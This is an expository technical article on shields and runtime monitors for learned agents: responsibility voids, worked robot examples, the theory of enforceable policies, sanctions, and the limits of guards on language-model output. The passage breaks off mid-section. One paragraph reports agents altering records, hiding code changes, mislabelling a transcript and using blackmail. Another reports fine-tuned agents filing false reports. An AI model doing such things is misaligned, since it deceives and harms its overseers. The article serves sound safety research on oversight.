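# Shields and runtime enforcement for learned agents when design-time responsibility guarantees fail

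## What a design-time responsibility guarantee promises, and how learned agents break it

Runtime enforcement means checking a system's actions while it runs and blocking or replacing those that break a formal rule. One tool for this is a shield, a component computed in advance that allows only actions after which the system can still avoid harm. Engineers build shields mainly for learned agents, which choose their actions by a rule acquired in training rather than written by hand. Examples include a neural network that steers a warehouse robot after reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and a language model that can call software tools.

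Shields supplement an older kind of assurance, the design-time guarantee, which is a property that designers prove before deployment to hold in every run. To attempt such a proof, they write an environment model and a specification. The model formally describes the possible states, the actions open to each party and the effects those actions can have. The specification formally separates allowed behaviour from forbidden behaviour. In a system with several agents, a responsibility guarantee means that whenever harm occurs, at least one party could have prevented it. This is much weaker than a proof that no harm will occur, because it rules out only harm that nobody could have prevented and leaves the parties to prevent the rest.

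### Strategies, responsibility and the void

Verification researchers often treat the environment model as a game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone in wind. The drone picks a direction, the environment picks where the wind carries it, and the two choices together determine the next position. The environment is an opponent that may make the worst possible choice at every step. The game ignores probabilities, so a rare gust counts as much as an ordinary one. With several agents in the model, each agent's opponents also include the other agents.

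A strategy to avoid harm is a way for one party to choose its actions so that no harm occurs, whatever the other parties do. Logicians have a standard notation for the claim that such a strategy exists. In alternating-time temporal logic, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the group of agents A can enforce the property γ, and software can test such formulas on a model (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*).

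Formal definitions of responsibility draw on a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that a person is responsible for an act only if the person "could have done otherwise". Computer scientists interpret the quoted words as "had, at some point, a strategy to avoid the outcome", and they call the result counterfactual responsibility. Their definitions are stronger than the principle because they count everyone who had such a strategy as responsible, however burdensome it would have been to use. The principle treats the ability to do otherwise only as a necessary condition, and Frankfurt constructed cases against even that.

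Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, put the idea into symbols. A decision process is a tree. At each inner node $v$ every agent $a$ picks an action $d$, all at the same moment, and the combination of picks fixes the next node. Each leaf carries one of two outcomes, which for present purposes are harm and safety. Write $Next^a_d(v)$ for the set of nodes that can come next once $a$ has picked $d$, over all possible picks of the others. Then $win_a(\text{safe})$ is the smallest set of nodes such that

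1. every safe leaf belongs to it, and
2. a node $v$ belongs to it if $a$ has some action $d$ with $Next^a_d(v) \subseteq win_a(\text{safe})$.

A program can compute this set by working backward from the leaves, and it contains exactly the nodes from which $a$ has a strategy to avoid harm. Agent $a$ is responsible at a harmful leaf if the path from the root to that leaf passes through at least one decision node in $win_a(\text{safe})$. A harmful leaf at which nobody is responsible is a responsibility void, also called a responsibility gap, and a process without such leaves is gap-free. (Naumov and Tao ask for a responsible agent at every leaf, good or bad, and prove that gap-free processes in this sense always hand some agent full control over the outcome.)

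Their example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman missiles. The President must authorise the launch, then two officers 12 feet apart must turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch alone. If an enemy attacks and no missile flies, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. The tree is the same in both cases, but the outcome being regretted is different.

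Voids occur in real institutions. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a state board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. Suppose the board refuses, the prisoner is executed, and he later turns out to be innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused, and the governor never had a say. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use this case to show that making the parties act in a fixed order does not always remove a void. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) describes how Montana closed a potential void, perhaps by accident, when its House of Representatives approved a new clemency procedure in January 2015. That November, the governor granted clemency to the prisoner whose case the paper follows.

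Many people would blame the board anyway, because its refusal alone settled the matter. That judgement uses a different notion, seeing-to-it responsibility, which applies to a party whose own action made the outcome unavoidable. The paper on extensive form games proves that its version of this notion is independent of counterfactual responsibility, so a counterfactual void does not mean that nobody did anything wrong.

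### Two robots at a crossing

Two warehouse robots, A and B, approach a shared crossing from different aisles. Each starts 1.5 m from the crossing and moves at 2 m/s. Every 0.1 s, each robot chooses between Go, which takes it 0.2 m further, and Brake, which commits it to a full stop. Harm means both robots enter the crossing.

On a dry floor the robots brake at 2 m/s². Their stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 4/4 = 1.0 m. A robot that brakes at once stops 0.5 m short of the crossing. After two Gos it is 1.1 m away and can still stop with 0.1 m to spare. After a third it is 0.9 m away and will enter the crossing even if it brakes.

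A collision happens only if both robots enter, so either robot can prevent it alone. In the notation above, the starting node lies in both $win_A(\text{safe})$ and $win_B(\text{safe})$. Each robot can brake at any of eight decision points or never, so it has nine options, and there are 81 possible runs. Both robots enter in 36 of them. Every run passes through the starting node, so the check returns both robots as responsible for each of these 36 collisions, and the process has no responsibility void.

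Researchers disagree about whether it is good for several parties to be responsible for the same harm. Jiang and Naumov consider this a defect, which they call diffusion of responsibility, because each party can blame the others. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, consider it a safeguard and look for processes in which several parties could have prevented each harm.

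On a wet floor the robots brake at only 1 m/s² and need 2.0 m to stop. Even a robot that brakes at its first decision reaches the crossing at 1 m/s and stops 0.5 m past the edge. Both robots enter the crossing in all 81 runs. The starting node is in neither winning set, and nobody is responsible.

This void is more severe than most in the literature. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories on the shores of three lakes, each of which has to dump a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it. Two loads in the same lake kill the fish. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all three lakes survive, since the other two can always pick the lake they share. But if the factories choose in turn and one company controls the last two, that company can always put the three loads in different lakes, and the void disappears. Joint control does not help on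 the wet floor, because even a single controller with both brakes could do nothing from 1.5 m.

The only useful decisions, setting the speed at 2 m/s and sending the robots out on that floor, came before the tree begins. If the environment model included them, the designers could find someone responsible for the same collision. Whether they find a responsibility void therefore depends partly on where they place the root of the tree.

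### Why the party must also know the strategy

In these examples every party sees the whole situation. With incomplete information, having a strategy is not enough, because a party may not know which strategy will work. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, imagine a truck whose brakes fail as it nears an intersection. The driver of a car on the other road sees its flashing lights. She knows that either slowing down or accelerating will avoid a collision, but she cannot judge the truck's speed and so cannot tell which. She slows down and they collide.

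The driver is responsible by the plain definition, because accelerating would have saved her. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to agree, and add a condition. A party is responsible only if one action would have prevented the harm in every situation the party could not distinguish from the real one. A self-driving car that takes the driver's place and receives the truck's exact speed by radio meets this condition, so it is responsible.

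Their 2025 paper extends this to decisions in several steps. It replaces $win_a$ with a smaller set, $ewin_a$. An action $d$ now qualifies a node $v$ only if $Next^a_d([v]_a) \subseteq ewin_a(\text{safe})$, where $[v]_a$ is the group of nodes that $a$ cannot distinguish from $v$. The set also includes nodes where every available action leads into it, since the party needs no knowledge to get through safely there.

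In the crossing example, suppose the environment model contains both floors and the robots cannot sense whether the floor is wet or dry. Braking at once works on the dry floor but fails on the wet one, so no action works on both. Under the stricter definition, neither robot is then responsible for a collision, even when the floor is dry. Yet Brake was no worse than Go on either floor, so a robot that kept going had no excuse in any ordinary sense.

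*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) compares several measures of responsibility on cases such as climate policy and voting. It raises the general worry that a measure which excuses the ignorant may give parties a reason to stay ignorant. Under such a measure, a warehouse operator could remove two responsible parties from the analysis by not buying a floor sensor. The paper's own view is that a party unsure whether its action will matter has to assume that it will. On that view, not knowing the floor's condition would not excuse continuing.

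### What the check costs

The crossing is easy to check because its 81 runs fit in a table. Ten robots at one crossing, with nine courses each, would have about 3.5 billion runs. Designers of large systems therefore describe the allowed combinations with a compact logical formula instead of a list, and checking then becomes hard in a precise sense.

Jiang and Naumov study a very restricted case, in which $n$ agents act once each, in a fixed order, and each agent sees all earlier choices. A formula $\gamma$ is true for the permissible combinations, and $c_i$ stands for agent $i$'s choice. Given the choices made before its turn, agent $i$ had a strategy to avoid the violation if

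$$S_i \;=\; \exists c_i\; \forall c_{i+1}, \dots, c_n :\; \gamma ,$$

that is, if some choice of its own would have made $\gamma$ true whatever the later agents did. The process is free of voids if

$$\forall c_1, \dots, c_n :\; \neg\gamma \rightarrow (S_1 \lor \dots \lor S_n),$$

so that in every run that violates $\gamma$ at least one agent had such a choice. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding this is $\Pi_3$-complete. That means the problem is as hard as any question of the form "for every x, is there a y such that for every z this condition holds?", for which nobody knows a method that avoids an exponential amount of work in the worst case.

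The result concerns the compact formula. Jiang and Naumov cite earlier work that gives a polynomial-time check for a tree written out in full, but that tree can be exponentially large in the number of agents. On standard assumptions, the theorem rules out a fast procedure that works for every system a designer might submit, though particular systems may still be easy to check.

### Four ways the guarantee fails

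Even if the designers have run the check and found no void, harm can still occur and the guarantee can still prove worthless in four ways, only one of which a shield fixes.

The agent may have a safe option and not take it. At 1.1 m on the dry floor, robot A can stop, but the guarantee is only that this option exists. It does not make a trained network choose Brake, and a good training score does not show that the network will. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for sliding into the lava. Over five runs, the agents without a shield reached a reasonable average reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents whose shield capped the risk of each action at 0.01 or 0.001 had few accidents and reached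 a high reward early. The grid is a toy world and the accidents happened during training, so the experiment does not measure how often deployed robots fail. It does show that an agent can earn a reasonable reward and still behave unsafely, even when it has safer moves available.

Language models with tools can also take harmful actions that violate explicit instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human stand-in. In an earlier set of its tests, agents used blackmail, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behaviour in those tests.

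Designers could instead try to prove in advance that the trained network always takes the safe option. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) review these attempts in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The most mature methods test one decision at a time, for example whether a navigation network ever outputs "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead and the sensor readings are slightly off. Answering this exactly is NP-hard, and finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action is harder still. On one collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs, while an approximate one covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds. Even if each step is safe on its own, a long run may not be, because small errors can accumulate. The survey leaves open when checking each agent separately is enough to make a team safe. Verification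 is harder for language models, and Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that their opaque reasoning and continual updates make formal verification before deployment impractical.

A shield avoids this difficulty because it works without looking inside the network. If the network outputs Go at 1.1 m, the shield checks Go against the environment model, rejects it and applies Brake. When the environment model is right and the specification covers the harm, the shield ensures that the system always takes the safe option, which the network alone could have taken but might not have.

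The option may also exist only in the environment model. If the designers proved their guarantee for a dry floor and somebody mops the aisle, the stopping distance may grow from 1.0 m to 2.0 m. The check still returns two responsible parties, although there are none in the actual warehouse. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions for which a system was trained or modelled and those it meets in use. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, whereas real systems face model mismatch, disturbances and conditions that change over time.

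A shield built from the same environment model has the same error. It allows two Gos and applies Brake at 1.1 m, so the robot stops 0.9 m past the edge of the crossing. Estimating the model from data does not by itself remove the problem. One baseline in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a shield built on the most likely transition probabilities given the observed data. It often earns high reward, but it ignores how uncertain the estimates are, so it has no theoretical guarantee and can lead to unsafe behaviour. Even a shield with a correct model of the wet floor would be too late at 1.5 m. It could help only by acting while more than 2.0 m remained. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists where no safe action exists, and they suggest lowering the safety requirement in such cases, which at a crossing means accepting some collisions.

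In other cases the designers left the harm out of the specification. For the crossing, harm means that both robots enter, so the outcome still counts as a success if robot A brakes hard and its load slides off onto a worker. In the example of the factories by the lakes, responsibility depends on how harm is defined. Suppose the first two factories dump into Lake B and kill its fish. Both are responsible if harm means dead fish in Lake B, since either could have used its other lake. Neither is responsible if harm means dead fish in any lake, because dumping elsewhere might have killed the fish there. The narrow definition gives the designer a clean result, but nobody has checked what happens to the other two lakes. A shield enforces the specification it receives, so it allows every action that leads only to unlisted harms. It can even cause such harms, since the shield itself may force the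 hard stop that drops the load.

Finally, the agent that could have prevented the harm may be a program that cannot be held accountable. On the dry floor, the check names A and B, which satisfies the definition but is of little use to an injured person. Naumov and Tao distinguish two meanings of "responsibility gap". In one, the design of the process leaves no single agent with the power to prevent the outcome. In the other, an agent had that power but lacks moral agency, as small children, animals and many AI systems do. The formal check is built to detect the first kind of gap, so a system can pass it even if every responsible party it returns is software. Jiang and Naumov remark in a footnote that legal and moral responsibility for artificial agents should, at present, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That is a reasonable default, but the proof that robot A had a strategy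 doesn't show what its owner could have done, because the owner does not choose between Go and Brake every 0.1 s.

A shield does not repair this failure either, since it is another program. With a shield, it is also harder to find a person who can answer for an action, because the action carried out may be the agent's choice or the shield's replacement for it. Ferrando lists this among the open problems of monitoring language models, since people still need to be able to see who is responsible when a system acts on a model's suggestion after a monitor has filtered it.

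## Deciding what can be enforced while the system runs

A shield needs a rule it can enforce. If it only watches the system run, it cannot enforce the guarantee that the designers proved before deployment, which is that somebody could have prevented each harm. This limit follows from a theory of monitoring that security researchers developed for firewalls, operating systems and similar software.

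### Safety, liveness and the power to halt

In this theory a run is a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and a property $P$ is a test that each run passes or fails by itself. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, every run $\sigma$ that fails has a finite beginning $\sigma'$ that no continuation $\tau$ can repair:

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall \tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \neg P(\tau).$$

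"The two robots never both enter the crossing" is a safety property, because once both have entered, nothing that follows undoes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning $\sigma$ still has some continuation that passes:

$$\forall \text{ finite } \sigma \;\; \exists \tau \succeq \sigma :\; P(\tau).$$

"Robot A eventually delivers its load" is a liveness property, because however long A has waited, it may still deliver. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone.

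*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that checks each step of a program just before it happens and can only allow the step or halt the program. The monitor observes one run, so the rule it enforces must be a test on single runs. It cannot look ahead, so it must halt a run whose beginning breaks the rule, even if a later step would have corrected the violation. It must also halt after finitely many steps, so every run that breaks the rule must do so at some definite point. These three conditions imply that the rule is a safety property.

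One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read", can enforce this. This kind of monitor cannot enforce the rule that a customer who has paid eventually receives the service, because delivery always remains possible, so at no point has the rule been broken. The monitor can block everything else the seller tries to do after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing and never deliver.

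A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Halting the program does not enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore divides actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login within 3 time units of a failure" by refusing logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within 3 time units of a request", because a tick of the clock breaks that rule and the monitor can only observe ticks.

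Robots produce many events of the second kind. After a third Go on the dry floor, a monitor cannot prevent robot A from entering the crossing, just as it cannot prevent a clock tick. Waiting until the second robot reaches the edge would be too late, so the monitor has to block an earlier action that it controls, the Go at 1.1 m.

### What inserting and suppressing actions adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), compared monitors with different powers. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. A truncation automaton is a monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program. They proved that, when transparency means identical output, truncation automata enforce exactly the safety properties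 that the empty run satisfies and that a program can check on any finite run.

An edit automaton can also suppress the program's actions and insert actions of its own. This lets it hold back a doubtful series of actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then release the whole series once it proves legal. Edit automata can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. The monitor withholds every action until the program writes the record.

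The method works for rules under which an infinite run is legal exactly when it keeps returning to a legal state. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules renewal properties and prove that every safety property is one. With two or more resources, the rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed is not a renewal property, because a program can overlap their use forever, closing each one in turn but never having both closed at once.

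Schneider judged that replacing a forbidden step with an allowed one, instead of halting, makes no material difference. This is compatible with the edit automaton's extra power, because most of that power comes from delaying actions, which works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen what the program does with the reply. The same holds for a robot's next 0.2 m of movement. A shield can suppress Go and insert Brake, but it has to do so at once, so in practice designers of shields for physical systems work with safety properties.

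### Why "someone is responsible" is not a test on a run

Suppose neither robot ever brakes. Each one's log shows Go at 1.5 m, at 1.3 m and so on into the crossing. The logs are the same on the dry and wet floors, since the floor makes a difference only when a robot brakes. But both robots are responsible for the collision on the dry floor, and neither is on the wet floor. A monitor that judges responsibility from the logs alone must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

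A floor sensor would settle this particular case, but responsibility would still depend on runs that did not happen. Schneider's analysis helps show this. If a rule can be checked on each run separately, removing possible runs can never break it, because the remaining runs still pass. On the dry floor, all 36 collisions have two responsible parties. But if the engineers block Brake to keep loads from sliding off, only one of the 81 runs remains, and it ends in a collision for which nobody is responsible.

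So "someone is responsible" is not a property in the technical sense, and a monitor of Schneider's kind cannot enforce it. The example also shows that enforcing one sensible rule can break a responsibility guarantee that held before, so designers who add a shield should repeat the responsibility check with the shield included in the environment model.

Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, show what a single run can establish about strategies. If the run reaches the goal, all the agents acting together can reach it. If it misses the goal, the agents cannot count on reaching it without cooperating. Neither result settles what one agent could have guaranteed alone, which is needed to judge responsibility. Ferrando and Malvone's method therefore checks strategic claims before deployment, on the parts of the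 model where every agent sees the whole state. A monitor then checks the remaining, purely temporal part of the formula on the actual run.

### Two substitutes

The engineer has to enforce something else, and the two natural choices are "no collision" and "stay in states from which a named party can still avoid a collision". If the named party is A, the second rule means staying inside the set $win_A(\text{safe})$. Whether a state belongs to this set depends on runs that may never happen, but the designers can compute the set in advance from the environment model. The shield can then check membership from the current state alone. Leaving the set is a bad event that happens at a definite time, so the second rule is a safety property, and the shield can block the last action before a violation.

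On the dry floor, 45 of the 81 runs are free of collisions. Keeping A inside $win_A(\text{safe})$ means blocking its third Go unless B has already committed to a stop, and 39 runs satisfy that rule. The rule excludes the other six collision-free runs, in which B brakes at its third decision while A drives on, because the shield must allow or block A's Go before B's choice at that moment is known. Schneider makes the general point that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the intended one, but may forbid acceptable runs or, in the extreme case, everything.

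The rule has to name a party. If it requires only that someone can still avoid the collision, two simultaneous Gos at 1.1 m violate it, but blocking either one would be enough, and the rule does not determine which one to block. If the rule names A, A's Go is blocked and A bears the whole burden of yielding.

Both substitutes are stricter than the design-time guarantee, which allows all 36 collisions. They also fail completely on the wet floor, where no run avoids a collision. Ligatti and colleagues prove the general result that no sound monitor can enforce a rule that no run satisfies.

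### Blocking violations or punishing them

Researchers who study multi-agent systems have long discussed a similar choice about norms, the rules that agents ought to follow. A system can regiment a norm, which makes violations impossible, or use sanctions, which attach consequences to violations. The word "enforcement" can be confusing here, because *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) uses it for detecting and sanctioning violations, whereas runtime enforcement by a shield is a form of regimentation.

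Regimentation makes violations impossible, which reduces an agent's autonomy, while a sanction works like a fine that the agent may decide to pay. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives an example where that freedom is useful. A 10 km road has a limit of 15 km/h, so a car that obeys it needs 40 minutes, but the designers want no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. If the only penalty is a small fine, some cars will speed and meet the 35-minute target, which no car could do if the system made speeding impossible. Sanctions also leave the set of possible runs unchanged, so they do not affect an earlier responsibility check the way blocking Brake did.

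A sanction works only if somebody detects the violation. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe three robots that may not enter an occupied office, in a building with cameras in only some of the corridors. Two robots break the rule in corridors without cameras, and a monitor that relies on its direct observations sanctions neither. They propose reconstructing the unseen moves from the recorded ones. A shield has a similar problem, since it cannot block an action that bypasses it.

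A sanction also has to influence the agent's choice. A trained network with fixed weights and no input that registers fines will act the same way after a fine as before it. Language-model agents, however, can respond to announced consequences. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models acted as competing firms deciding how much to produce, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance and in 5.6% when a public rule set attached sanctions to evidence of coordination. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. The reduction under sanctions is impressive for market behaviour, but a 5.6% rate would be unacceptable for collisions, and a fine after a collision comes too late for the people involved.

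Agents can also misuse sanctions against each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents in three simulated environments report rule-breakers, and the system removed anyone who was reported. Half of the agents were bad actors, some of them language models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the task. In two of the environments, these fine-tuned agents filed so many false reports that compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. In the third, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because other agents' overfishing hurt them too. A design that tracked how reliable each agent had been and raised the penalty for repeated misbehaviour halved the rate of wrongful removals while removing as many bad agents.

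Sanctions therefore suit frequent, detectable and reversible harms among agents that respond to incentives. The crossing fails at least the reversibility condition, and engineers use shields for such cases.

### What a "verified" specification can mean

Engineers often describe a shield's rules as "verified", which can refer to three different claims. A proof can establish only two of them.

One claim is that the rules are consistent with each other and imply the stated invariants, the conditions that must hold in every state. This can be checked by logic. For the road above, a program that checks the speed limit against the 35-minute objective would find the conflict before any car drove. For the crossing, the list of 39 permitted runs shows that the rule for A implies "no collision", assuming a stopping distance of 1.0 m.

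Another claim is that the enforcer implements the rules. Proving this is ordinary program verification, and established tools can handle monitors of Schneider's kind. The proof has to cover more than the decision logic because, as Schneider points out, the enforcer must receive every relevant action, and the program it controls must not be able to tamper with the enforcer's memory.

The remaining claim is that the environment model is true. Engineers can measure the floor, test the brakes and watch for changes, but they cannot prove that the model is true. On the mopped aisle, both robots enter the crossing because the model is wrong, even though the logic and the code are still correct.

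The same gap exists between the words in a rule and the events they stand for. In Schneider's file example, the monitor prevents the program from sending messages after a file read only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one.

### Which rules on language-model output a program can decide

For language models, the first obstacle may be that no program can determine whether an output breaks the rule. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study when a guard can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their main theorem is that, for a model that can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a string is forbidden.

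One direction is immediate, since a program that decides the rule is itself an exact guard. For the other direction, suppose that somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a given string is forbidden. They can run through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string, which it eventually must, and then look at the guard's verdict. The guard therefore decides the rule. If the rule is undecidable, every guard is wrong on infinitely many strings. (If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact.)

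| What the rule forbids | What checks it | Does an exact check exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Text containing banned phrases from a fixed list or simple pattern | Guard on the text | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic, while allowing all true ones | Guard on the text | No |
| Programs that would perform a harmful action when run | Guard on the text | No |
| The same, if each program halts within a number of steps computable from its text | Guard on the text | Yes, by running the program |
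| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader, with unlimited time and memory, to a harmful action | Guard on the text | No |
| Any fixed set of outputs, if the model's outputs have a maximum length | Guard on the text | Yes, but no general method builds the guard from the length |
| A listed harmful action by a running program | Monitor on the actions | Yes |
| Delivery of a text that an undecidable rule forbids | Monitor on the actions | No |

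The entry on harmful programs follows from the halting problem. For any program, we can write a second one that simulates it and deletes a database if the simulation finishes. A guard that could always tell whether the second program is harmful could also tell whether the first one halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that for every program. A monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. It lets the simulation run and stops the program if it tries to delete the database.

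The negative results are narrower than the title suggests. The main theorem does not apply to deployed models, because they have a maximum output length, although the exact guard that exists in principle may be impossible to find or require too much computation to run. The theorem also counts strings and gives no minimum error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and only rarely blocks something permitted. The theorem is still an argument against contracts or regulations that demand a model "never" produce text defined by its meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, for a specified use and adversary.

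The positive result for monitors is more useful to an engineer, and it is one reason for rules on language-model agents to cover their tool calls as well as their text. It holds only if the designers can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each of them. Deleting a database through a tool call can meet these conditions. Writing an ordinary file whose contents will harm whoever follows them does not, because the monitor would have to judge the text. Entering the crossing does not meet them either, since by then nothing can stop the robot. A shield instead applies the rule to the earlier Go, and because the crossing has finitely many states, a program can work out in advance which Gos to block.

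## Building a shield and choosing what it does when it blocks

For a system with finitely many states, a shield can be a table that lists the permitted actions in each state. Computing the table doesn't require the trained network, so the same table works with any network that controls the same robot in the same place.

### Combining the environment model with the specification

The state of the environment does not always show whether an action would break a rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. When the tank contains 50 litres and the valve is open, the controller may close the valve only if it opened at least three seconds ago, and the water level does not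 show when it opened.

The program therefore translates the specification into an automaton, which tracks what the rules depend on at each step of the run and enters an error state when the run breaks a rule. The program then pairs the states of the environment model with those of the automaton. For the tank, this product has 602 states. For the crossing, the automaton needs no memory, because the positions of the two robots already show whether both have entered.

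Alshiekh and colleagues also construct the product so that a run counts as a success for the shield if the environment ever does something the model excludes. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, and without this convention an impossible event, such as a tank filling instantly, would defeat every shield. The proof therefore does not cover runs that stop fitting the model, such as one in which robot A slides on a mopped floor.

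### Working backward from harm

The program now solves a safety game on the product. It starts with the set $U$ of unsafe states, in which harm has occurred. In each round it adds every state from which the environment can force the system into the set, whatever the system does. If $T(s,a,e)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the environment responds with $e$, then

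$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \forall a\; \exists e :\; T(s,a,e) \in D_i \,\}.$$

The program stops at a fixpoint, when a round adds no new states. The states added along the way are dangerous, meaning that harm has not happened but the system can no longer guarantee avoiding it. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. In state $s$ the shield permits an action $a$ if $T(s,a,e) \in W$ for every response $e$. The running time is linear in the size of the product.

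On a finite tree, this gives the same set as $win_A(\text{safe})$, which the responsibility check computed by working backward from the safe outcomes. A shield often has to work on a system that may never reach a final outcome, so its program removes the dangerous states and keeps the rest.

In the crossing example, the shield controls robot A and treats B as part of the environment. Suppose B has not yet braked. If A enters the crossing, B can enter too, so the program starts from the states in which A is in the crossing. At 0.1 m, both Go and Brake take A into the crossing, since A needs 1.0 m to stop. The first round therefore adds 0.1 m to the set. The next four rounds add 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 m, because from each of these distances Go leads to a distance already in the set and Brake cannot stop A before the crossing. At 1.1 m, Brake stops A 0.1 m short of the crossing, so the sixth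 round adds nothing and the computation ends.

The winning region contains 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 m. The shield permits Go at distance $d$ if $d - 0.2 \geq 1.0$, so A may go at 1.5 m and 1.3 m but must brake at 1.1 m. If B has already committed to stopping short of the crossing, every distance is safe for A and the shield permits every action.

The tank's table also accounts for future steps. Once the valve opens, it can let in 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may reopen, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4.

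### Correctness and minimal interference

A shield is correct if every run it allows satisfies the specification and it never leaves the agent without a permitted action. Both properties follow from the computation. If every action in a state could lead to a dangerous state, the program would have marked that state as dangerous. So each state in $W$ has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions lead only to states in $W$. A system that starts in $W$ therefore stays there, but the shield guarantees nothing for a system that starts outside it, like the robots on the wet floor at 1.5 m.

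Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield does this. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, but in which the action would create some chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. The observations cannot rule out that environment, so the shield has to block the action.

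In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) compares shields by the set of situations in which they change what an agent would have done. The best shield is a correct one that interferes only where every other correct shield would too. For safety games such a shield always exists, and it never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the specification whatever the environment did. Other specifications may have no best shield. If an agent must press a button at least once, at any time, a correct shield has to force the press at some point, and it then interferes needlessly with any agent that would have pressed the button one step later.

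Whether interference counts as minimal depends on the environment model. A cautious engineer might enter a stopping distance of 1.2 m instead of 1.0 m. The shield would then block Go at 1.3 m, and on the dry floor A would stop 0.3 m short of the crossing. This interference is minimal under the cautious model but unnecessary on the real floor. The definition also gives every intervention the same weight, as Cano Córdoba notes, so a slight change of course counts as much as an emergency stop.

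### Accepting a small risk

In some systems, every action can lead to harm in the worst case. For example, a shield that assumes sensors may fail at every step finds no safe action, even though they fail only occasionally. Engineers then assign probabilities to the environment's possible behaviors and limit the risk of harm instead of ruling it out.

Let $m_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm within the next $h$ steps that any way of acting can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and for any other state $m_0(s) = 0$. The program fills in the remaining values step by step:

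$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m_{h-1}(s'), \qquad m_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $r_h(s,a)$ is the risk of the action. The shield permits $a$ if $r_h(s,a) \leq \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the operator sets.

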